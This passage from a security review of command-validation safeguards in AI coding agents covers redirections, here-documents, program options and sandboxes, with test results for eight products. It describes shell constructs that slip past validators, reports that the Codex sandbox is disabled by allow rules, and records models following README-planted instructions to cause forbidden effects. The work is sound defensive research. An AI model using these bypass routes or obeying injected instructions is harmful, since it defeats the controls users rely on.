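Here *files* is the policy for reading and writing files. Different forms need different checks:

| Form | Example | What to check |
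|---|---|---|
| Output | `git log > recent.txt` | Whether the agent may create or replace the target |
| Appended output | `echo done >> build.log` | Whether it may create or extend the target |
| Input | `sort < names.txt` | Whether it may read the target |
| Here-document | `cat <<EOF` | Whether the text contains commands |
| Descriptor duplication | `npm test 2>&1` | Whether the target is really a descriptor |
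| Process substitution | `diff <(sort a.txt) <(sort b.txt)` | The nested commands |

A redirection can appear before the program's name, between its arguments or after them. It can also follow a loop, as in `for f in *.py; do wc -l "$f"; done > counts.txt`, where it applies to every command inside the loop.

A redirection's target is a word, so bash expands it too. For example, `npm test > "logs/$(date +%F).txt"` saves the test output in a file named with today's date. The validator can check the `date` command and confirm that the path begins with `logs/`, but ruling out a file outside that directory also requires knowing what `date +%F` can print.

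safecmd, a Python library that checks commands against an allowlist, substitutes known values in output targets. It parses the text with shfmt, a shell parser written in Go, and expands `~` and environment variables in each target. It then makes the path absolute, resolves `..` and compares the result with a list of permitted locations. By default these are the current directory, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`. A user who accepts the default also accepts redirections that replace source files in the current directory. safecmd's developers say that it gives no safety guarantees and can't replace a sandbox for untrusted code.

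Bash gives a special meaning to a few redirection targets under `/dev`, including some that open network connections, as GNU explains. A validator should therefore accept individual names there, such as `/dev/null`, and not the whole directory.

Duplicating a file descriptor usually doesn't affect any additional files. In `npm test 2>&1 | tail -20`, the shell sends error messages wherever normal output is already going. A validator can approve this form if it approves both commands. But `>&` followed by a file name, as in `npm test >& build.log`, writes both kinds of output to that file. Both forms use `>&`, so the validator has to check the target to tell them apart. longline makes this check possible by recording the operator and the target separately.

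The order of redirections also matters. `ls > files.txt 2>&1` sends both normal output and errors to the file, while `ls 2>&1 > files.txt` sends only normal output there. Both commands need the same approval check because both write to `files.txt`.

Process substitution resembles a redirection but works as an expansion. For `diff <(sort a.txt) <(sort b.txt)`, the validator can't predict the two file names `diff` will receive, but bash chooses them, so only the nested commands need approval. In the form `>(...)`, the nested command receives data and may contain its own redirection. For example, `npm test | tee >(grep FAIL > failures.txt)` writes to `failures.txt` from inside the substitution.

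Li found that four of the eight products left output redirections unguarded. In those products, a user who allows a program that only prints text may also have allowed it to overwrite files.

### Here-documents

Whether the text of a here-document can run commands depends on how the agent writes the end marker:

```
cat <<EOF > notes.txt
Built on $(date)
EOF
```

A here-document can write text containing `$(date)` to `notes.txt`. If its marker is unquoted (`<<EOF`), bash runs `date` and writes the output to the file, so the validator has to search the text for variables, arithmetic and command substitutions. If the marker is quoted (`<<'EOF'`), bash copies the characters `$(date)` into the file without running `date`, so the text is fixed before the command runs.

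The here-document only supplies input, and the `>` creates the file. A validator that checks only the program's name finds `cat`, which most read-only policies allow.

Li's replay of 60 recorded agent sessions shows how often this combination occurs. OpenCode allowed 542 commands under a read-only policy. After excluding expected side effects such as refreshes of git's index, Li counted 64 of these (11.8%) as over-allows. Fifty-nine were here-documents that `cat` wrote to files. Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each had four over-allows on the same sessions, all in-place edits with `sed -i`, so the here-documents account for nearly all of the difference.

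The agents in those sessions were fixing bugs, and many of the files were probably test scripts that a user would have accepted. The 59 cases are evidence that the read-only policy failed, but not that anyone lost data. Harm is still possible, because in a separate benchmark of 250 attack runs, a gate based on OpenCode's checks let 39 succeed, all of which used output redirections.

Guarding redirections would stop these writes but cause many prompts, since agents regularly create files this way. A user who wants fewer prompts can permit output to a particular directory and keep `cat` itself read-only. The validator can then allow `cat <<'EOF' > scratch/test_api.py` without allowing the same command to replace `src/api.py`.

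Codex's special path for here-documents ignores extra redirections. This matters little for `python3`, which can write files anyway, but it would matter for `cat`.

### Assignments before a command

According to GNU, when bash runs `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, it adds the variable to `npm`'s environment and leaves the current shell unchanged. If no command follows the assignment, as in `NODE_ENV=test`, the assignment changes the current shell and affects later commands.

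The Bash Reference Manual gives an order that is easy to get wrong. Bash sets the assignments aside, expands the other words, carries out the redirections and only then processes the assigned values. These two lines therefore behave differently:

- `dir=dist ls "$dir"` expands `$dir` before the assignment takes effect, so `ls` receives the old value.
- `dir=dist; ls "$dir"` completes the assignment first, so `ls` receives `dist`.

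A validator that substitutes `dist` in both lines would check the wrong path in the first.

An assigned value is always a single string. Oregon State University's *Variable Assignment and Redirection* explains that the shell expands variables and substitutions in it but doesn't split it or match it against file names. After `files=*.py`, the variable holds the pattern `*.py`. A later `wc -l $files` expands the pattern using the files that exist at that point.

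An assignment can also run a program, even when no command follows it. In `today=$(date)`, bash runs `date` to get the value. A validator that checks only named commands at the top level would miss `date`.

The argument list doesn't show how a variable assignment affects a program. `PATH` can change which file bash runs for a name such as `npm`, and some programs write a log or load extra settings when a particular variable is set. Li found that inline variables of this kind caused some over-allows.

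One defense is to list dangerous variables. agent-code-lib, a Rust library for building agents, parses commands with tree-sitter-bash and reports a violation if a command assigns any of nine variables, including `PATH`, `IFS` and `BASH_ENV`. Such a list can't cover the variables of every program a user may install. Claude Code and ShellPlan instead accept only variables known to be safe, so an unfamiliar name leads to a prompt.

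agent-code-lib also has a check that gives up some of the benefit of parsing. It searches the text of each command substitution for network tools, including the letters `nc` followed by a space, for the tool netcat. The harmless command `wc -l $(grep -l "func main" *.go)` contains those letters at the end of `func`, so agent-code-lib reports a network command. The tree already shows that the nested program is `grep`, and comparing program names would avoid the false alarm.

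### The working directory and other carried state

`cd` writes no files, but it changes the meaning of every relative path that follows. After `cd packages/api`, a redirection to `notes.txt` creates `packages/api/notes.txt`.

`cd` can also fail, and what happens next depends on the operator:

- `cd build && rm -r *` deletes nothing if `build` doesn't exist.
- `cd build; rm -r *` deletes the contents of the starting directory if `build` doesn't exist.

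`cd` may fail, so the validator has to keep a set of possible working directories. If *D* is the starting directory and *d* is the target of `cd`, a command after `&&` runs in *d*, while a command after `;` runs in *d* or *D*. The validator should accept a path only if it's acceptable from every directory in the set. After `cd "$dir"`, the working directory could be any directory, so the validator can check only absolute paths until another `cd` leads to a known absolute location.

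ShellPlan's results on the OpenHands sessions show that refusing `cd` altogether blocks many commands. Each of those commands began with a `cd` to a fixed directory, which is the easiest case to track. A validator could resolve later paths from that directory without running anything. It should also make sure that `CDPATH` is unset, because bash uses that variable to search other directories for a relative target.

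Changes made in a subshell, such as a new working directory, don't persist after it exits. In `(cd packages/api && npm test) && git status`, `git status` runs in the original directory. The command substitution `$(cd packages/api && pwd)` also leaves the original directory unchanged. The newer form `${ cd packages/api; }` runs in the current shell, and GNU's *3.5.4 Command Substitution* states that its side effects persist. A validator that treats both forms of substitution alike would resolve later paths from the wrong directory.

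Variables, functions and options carry over in the same way. For example, `set -f` turns off filename expansion, so a later `ls *.py` looks for a file literally named `*.py`. A validator can track an unconditional change on the same line, but after `npm test && set -f`, the setting depends on whether the tests pass. The validator then has to check both cases or ask the user.

Whether shell state carries over from one command to the next depends on the agent's design. Most of the agents Li studied start a new shell process for each command, so variables and options disappear when that process ends. In Roo Code, which uses a terminal's shell, an earlier `cd` or assignment probably still applies. A validator for such an agent needs the terminal's current state, unless the agent resets that state before each command.

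### How three validators treat each construct

The source code of Codex, longline and agent-code-lib shows which response each uses. For longline, the table describes what its parser passes to the policy rules, which determine the verdict.

| Construct | Codex | longline | agent-code-lib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, `"$HOME"` | Refuses to split the script | Marks the argument unsafe | Has no check for it |
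| Command substitution, `$(date)` | Refuses | Extracts the nested command and marks the argument unsafe | Collects the nested command and searches its text for network tools |
| Process substitution, `<(sort a.txt)` | Refuses | Extracts the nested command | Collects the nested command |
| Output redirection, `> out.txt` | Refuses, except alongside a here-document | Records the descriptor, operator and target | Searches the text for certain system paths |
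| Descriptor duplication, `2>&1` | Refuses | Records it with its own operator | Records it as a redirection |
| Here-document, `<<EOF` | Matches the program and its arguments if the script has exactly one command | Has no here-document operator in its list of redirections | Records it as a redirection |
| Assignment, `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Refuses, except alongside a here-document | Records the name and value | Compares the name with nine dangerous ones |
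| `cd packages/api` | Treats it as a trusted command | Passes it on as an ordinary command | Treats it as an ordinary command |

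## What the tests show about safety, prompts and the need for isolation

ParseGap, the testing framework that Li applied to eight coding agents, records both the validator's decision on a command and the command's effects. The validator's source code shows how its developers meant it to treat a construct, but not what happens when an approved command runs.

### How ParseGap tests a validator

ParseGap gives each command text to the product's unmodified validator and records the verdict. Whatever the verdict, it also runs the same text under Bash 5.2 in a Linux container with no network connection. It logs every program that starts and compares files before and after the run, both in the project and in a few directories outside it. It resets the project before each run.

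Let *effects*(*s*) be what ParseGap observes when bash runs the text *s*, and let *forbidden* be the effects that the policy rules out. A test case is active if the two overlap:

*effects*(*s*) ∩ *forbidden* ≠ ∅.

The validator over-allows *s* if *s* is active and *decision*(*s*) = allow. Text that looks dangerous but has no forbidden effect therefore doesn't count. For example, Li generated 420 combinations of shell syntax to produce such effects, but 15 of them didn't, so the scores use the other 405. The six attack suites have 4,174 active cases in total.

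The main policy is read-only. It allows 18 inspection programs, such as `ls`, `grep` and `wc`, six read-only git subcommands, and limited uses of `find` and `sed`. It forbids running any other program or making any lasting change to a file. Li wrote this policy in each product's rule format as closely as the format allowed. Reading a private file doesn't count as a violation, so the results don't measure leaks.

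Li traced the failures to 17 root causes, of which only seven are parse disagreements. Five involve program options, environment variables or redirections, two involve Codex's sandbox and its classifier for dangerous commands, and two are permissive defaults in unattended modes. The last is the fault in Qwen Code that lets a user's rule override a required prompt. These counts don't show how often each cause matters.

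### Prompts and mistakes on ordinary commands

One suite contains ordinary commands, of which 184 should be read-only and 316 are not. Li excluded 23 of the read-only ones because they were script fragments that couldn't run alone or used options found only on macOS. The table compares how often each validator escalated one of the remaining 161 with how often it over-allowed one of the 316:

| Validator | How it reads commands | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands over-allowed (of 316) |
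|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | tree-sitter-bash | 37 (23.0%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter-bash | 28 (17.4%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Continue | Hand-written parser | 18 (11.2%) | 18 (5.7%) |
| ShellPlan | Its own compiler | 12 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter-bash | 6 (3.7%) | 39 (12.3%) |
| Roo Code | Tokenizer library | 4 (2.5%) | 12 (3.8%) |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter-bash | 4 (2.5%) | 48 (15.2%) |
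| Qwen Code | tree-sitter-bash | 3 (1.9%) | 53 (16.8%) |
| Cline | Regular expressions | 0 | 219 (69.3%) |

Cline has no allowlist that could express the policy, so its row shows its standard check and isn't directly comparable.

Production agents that prompted the user less often mostly made more mistakes. Codex and Mistral Vibe made almost no mistakes but would have interrupted the user for about one harmless command in five. Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code rarely prompted the user but let through 12% to 17% of the commands that the policy forbids.

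Whether Codex's strictness is worth the extra prompts depends on how often an agent proposes a forbidden command. If 5% of 1,000 commands were forbidden and the rates in the table held, Codex would prompt for about 183 more harmless commands than Gemini CLI and allow about 6 fewer forbidden ones. That is roughly 31 needless prompts for each mistake avoided. If two-thirds of the commands were forbidden, as in the test suite, there would be less than one needless prompt per mistake avoided. A user guarding against a rare but serious mistake may accept 31 prompts to avoid one, but prompt fatigue makes it hard to keep reading them all.

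ShellPlan, Li's prototype that runs its own parsed plan, prompted less often than Codex and Mistral Vibe and had no over-allows. The difference between zero and two over-allows in 316 commands is too small to mean much, since a tool with a true rate of about 1% could still have none. The difference in prompts is larger, but Li designed both ShellPlan and the test.

Users would also see more prompts than the suite suggests. ShellPlan escalated about a quarter of the read-only steps in the recorded SWE-bench sessions, more than three times its rate in the table. Continue escalated 384 of the 564 read-only steps (68%) in all the recorded sessions. The suite contains mostly separate commands, so it may underrepresent forms that agents often used in those sessions, such as `cd` and chains of commands.

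### Deliberately difficult syntax

The syntax suite systematically combines shell constructs to find cases where a validator misses a forbidden effect. Another suite fills in attack templates, and Li ran it under three policies. The table shows results for two of these, the read-only policy and a denylist policy, which allows a broad set of programs but refuses specific named ones.

| Validator | Syntax suite, read-only policy (405 cases) | Attack templates, read-only policy (968 cases) | Attack templates, denylist policy (same cases) |
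|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 45.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 43.3% | 87.0% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 9.3% | 36.4% |
| Continue | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Codex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.4% |

Each percentage is the share of active cases that the validator allowed. The validators that use tree-sitter-bash, except Qwen Code's, allowed 1.5% to 4.0% of the syntax suite. Roo Code, which splits commands with a tokenizer library, allowed more than half.

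Roo Code did much better on ordinary commands. It made fewer mistakes on them than Gemini CLI, OpenCode or Qwen Code, and prompted the user about as rarely. A tokenizer may therefore be good enough for the commands a well-behaved agent usually writes. It is a poor choice if a repository file or web page can influence those commands, because an attacker can then choose syntax that the tokenizer handles badly.

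### Why the rates don't measure the parser alone

The products differ in too many other ways for the syntax suite to show that a syntax tree reduces mistakes from about 50% to about 3%. Qwen Code uses the same grammar as Gemini CLI and OpenCode but allowed more than ten times as many cases. Li attributes Qwen Code's high rates on the attack templates and published exploits to the fault in how it combines verdicts, which probably also explains most of its result on the syntax suite. Continue, which uses a hand-written parser, scored the same as OpenCode.

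The denylist column shows that changing the rules but not the parser more than tripled Codex's rate and raised Mistral Vibe's about eightfold. Not all of these increases are errors, because Li chose the active cases under the read-only policy, and a denylist permits some effects that this policy forbids. Still, switching from an allowlist to a denylist can remove more protection than a better parser would add.

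Rule formats also affect the scores. Codex has 12 over-allows on the syntax suite, but 6 when Li counts only the 396 cases where Codex's rules can express the policy. Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Qwen Code and Roo Code don't guard output redirections, so they can parse a command correctly and still allow a forbidden write.

Safety controls vary widely across coding agents. At one extreme, Barbaste and colleagues found that the research agent Mini-SWE-Agent had only limits on cost and the number of steps. At the other, Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox for three operating systems. Comparing whole products measures all these differences together.

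Li tested complete products, so the results don't isolate the parser's contribution. Measuring it would require running the same commands through several parsers and applying one set of rules to each parser's output. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a syntax tree doesn't make a validator safe if the rules applied to it are faulty.

### What a permitted program can do through its options

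Even a correct argument list from a parser does not show what the program will do with it. Many programs that people use only to print or search text can also write files or start other programs. One difficulty Joshi lists in building a permission layer is that some supposedly read-only commands can run other programs.

Li drew 55 active cases of this kind from the manual pages of common programs, using only programs that the read-only policy allows. They fall into three classes:

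- An argument or option names a file for the program to write.
- An option, or an instruction in the program's own small language, starts another program.
- An environment variable set in front of the command makes the program write a log or load extra settings.

Every validator allowed some of the 55 cases. Continue allowed 9, Mistral Vibe 20 and Codex 39. Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Roo Code allowed 41 each, Cline allowed 44 and Qwen Code 47. In 18 of the 55 cases, the permitted program started another program. Mistral Vibe allowed 7 of these 18 and Codex 8, while the other products Li reports figures for allowed 10 to 16.

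Codex's result is informative because Codex accepts so little syntax. Its list of allowed node types excludes most constructs that a validator could misread, but an option is usually a plain word, which the list allows.

A rule that allows `sort` without conditions allows every option of `sort`, including the one that writes to a file. A vendor could fairly say that these validators therefore did what the user asked, but few people read a manual page before writing such a rule, and some rule formats can't easily express a narrower one. For example, a rule that compares only the beginning of the argument list can't exclude an option that may appear anywhere later in the list.

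More precise rules help considerably. ShellPlan, which lists the options it permits, admitted none of the 55. But someone has to write and maintain a specification for every program, and no list of options can make a program safe if its purpose is to run code. For example, an agent that may edit the project and run `npm test` can run almost any code without using any unusual options.

Li also tested whether the failures occur when a language model operates the complete product. Two models received direct requests to run test commands in seven products whose rules should have blocked those commands. The forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials, and in most of the others the model declined to call the shell. In smaller tests, where the instructions came from a project's README file instead of the user, the forbidden effect occurred in 12 of 18 attempts on OpenCode and Roo Code.

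A team can't rely on the model to refuse what the validator misses. In trials with restrictive rules, one of the two models produced the effect in 32 of 33 trials and the other in 24 of 33. The trials used direct requests, so they show that an attack is possible but not how often one happens.

### The case for isolation

Isolation addresses this problem by limiting what a program can do after it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues from the experience of the company's security testers that a validator can inspect a command before it runs but can't control any other programs the command then starts. The operating system can control them, because a sandbox applies the same limits to every process inside it.

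The argument for isolation holds even with a better parser or better rules. Coding agents run code by design, and many write short scripts that they run once and discard. A validator that receives only the command `python check.py` has very little information about what the script will do, but a sandbox can prevent the script from changing files outside the project, whatever it contains.

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory. The sandbox should block network connections except to known destinations, so that a program can't send private data elsewhere. It should block writes outside the project, where a changed startup file could run later without restrictions. It should also block writes to the agent's configuration, even inside the project, because hooks and similar extensions often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA expects these limits to make lists of allowed and forbidden commands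 redundant, although the lists may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

NVIDIA also names prompt fatigue as a weakness of manual approval. It recommends asking for approval every time an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. Several agents let users save an approval for later uses, which NVIDIA considers inadequate for these actions.

Li's measurements support much of this argument. When Li ran Codex's read-only sandbox without approval rules, none of the 55 program-option cases made a lasting change to a file that ParseGap was monitoring. Nor did any of 28 attempts to change project files or any of 33 published exploits. The best production validator allowed 9 of the 55 program-option cases.

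This sandbox test counted only changes to files, so it doesn't show that the sandbox stopped programs from starting. Read-only mode is also too restrictive for much development work, such as fixing bugs. In Codex's workspace-write mode, which permits edits to the project, 4 of the 55 cases changed project files. The sandbox still blocked all eight attempts to alter git's internal files, and none of the 968 attack templates changed a monitored file outside the project.

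A sandbox protects against a validator's mistakes only if it stays on when the validator approves a command. Li found that Codex's allow rules turn the sandbox off, even when the user has selected read-only mode.

OpenAI documents this as the purpose of an allow rule, so removing it would mean changing a feature. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the company using such rules for its own engineers, for example to let `gh pr view` display a proposed change on GitHub. That command needs the network, which OpenAI turns off by default, and this is probably why the company uses a rule for it. Li reported the problem on 22 November 2026, and no fix was publicly known by the end of that month. Four days before Li's report, Bolin (2026) explained the sandbox's design for macOS, Linux and Windows in *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

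Codex users can reduce the risk by writing allow rules only for commands that must run outside the sandbox. If Codex would already run `grep` or `sort` inside the sandbox without asking, an allow rule adds little and removes the sandbox's protection against harmful command-line options.

### What a sandbox permits inside its own limits

A sandbox can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within the access it grants. In workspace-write mode, Codex's sandbox permitted all 20 of Li's attempts to change or delete ordinary project files. The mode is meant to allow such changes, and the operating system can't determine whether the user wanted a particular one. Similarly, if a project needs access to its git server, a sandbox that only filters network destinations will permit a push to `main` as well as a push to `docs`.

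Jing measured this limit in a separate experiment with 65 scripts. With no protection, 25 of them had effects that the policy forbids. A validator that checks the files and operations involved stopped all 25. An AppArmor profile, which tells the Linux kernel which files a program may use, applied the same policy but stopped all but 8, because a profile that grants a program access to an area can't also stop the program from destroying what is in it.

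Jing's validator needed the full text of each script. If it had received only the command that starts the script, it could have checked only a file name. In real use, an agent can run programs far too large to analyze this way, so a validator and a sandbox each cover cases that the other misses.

The experiment also shows how easily a validator can become impractical. The validator blocked none of the eight harmless scripts when it stopped only commands with a deny verdict, but it blocked all eight when it also stopped those with an ask verdict. All 532 ask verdicts came from comments and from code that Jing's test generator had added, not from real actions. After Jing removed that text, the stricter policy blocked nothing harmless.

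NVIDIA recommends letting the agent read and write inside the project without approval, except for configuration files, and leaves the user to deal with errors in the agent's output. This is easier to justify for a project under version control. If the agent deletes the `src` directory, the user can restore the last committed version, provided that the sandbox protected git's files. Uncommitted work and remote branches that the agent overwrites have no such backup.

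### What isolation costs

Developers often accept a weaker sandbox because a strict one can stop an agent from finishing its work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in twelve combinations of model and agent, including versions of Claude Code and Codex. Each combination attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times under each of three security policies. The strictest policy gave the agent no administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only, and limited network access to a fixed list of 205 domains.

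Every combination did worse under the strictest policy, but the cost took different forms:

| Model | Change in success rate | Change in average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the policy forbids. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. More often they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. In a closer study of two tasks, nearly all of the added cost came from agents working around a blocked step, for instance by compiling a tool they couldn't download.

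The loss was concentrated in the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A team can therefore estimate the loss before adopting a sandbox by running its usual build and test commands inside it. Network access deserves particular attention because, of the 675 trials that hit at least one restriction, 500 hit a network restriction.

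Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the policies hinder work, not how much harm they prevent. They also didn't compare a sandbox with approval prompts, so their results can't show which slows development more. A Terminal-Bench task may involve installing software from scratch, while a developer's own computer usually has the project's tools already, so the policies could hinder everyday work less.

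A sandbox can also fail open. GitLab runs its agents' jobs in a sandbox that needs certain permissions from the machine. If they were missing, the job ran without the sandbox and only logged a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make the job fail instead. A validator's developers face the same choice when the parser can't load, and it's just as easy to overlook because the job appears to work normally.

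### How far to trust these results

Li, the study's only author, also wrote the test suites and the prototype with the best scores. Outsiders can't fully check the results that involve unpatched flaws until the disclosure period ends, around 20 February 2027. The method leaves less room for bias, because each score depends on a product's own verdict and on what bash did. But Li still had to use judgment in choosing the cases. A suite with more redirections would have made OpenCode look worse, and one with more loops would have made Codex prompt more often.

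Jing's results show how much the source of the test cases can matter. On a fixed table of 61 cases, Jing's validator gave the expected verdict every time. On 216 commands translated from an earlier Windows benchmark, it allowed 30 that the earlier study expected to be blocked. Jing attributes 20 of these to problems with the translation and 10 to real differences in what the two systems protect. Jing alone wrote the cases and the rules, and he warns that they may share a blind spot. Jing and Li agree on the value of checking actions before they run and on what a sandbox misses, but Jing tested a different kind of validator, so his study doesn't replicate Li's rates.

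The product figures are for particular versions from November 2026. The tests of OpenCode, Cline and Continue used development code, and OpenCode has since adopted another parser. The developers of Roo Code and Continue had archived their projects before Li reported the flaws, so those two may never receive fixes. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated testing. Claude Code isn't among the eight tools tested, so the table isn't evidence for or against it.

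All the suites ran under Bash 5.2 on Linux. Li notes that zsh handles the input that triggers the tree-sitter-bash defect the same way as bash, but reports no rates for zsh. Mac users whose agents run commands in zsh could see more parse disagreements than the tables show.
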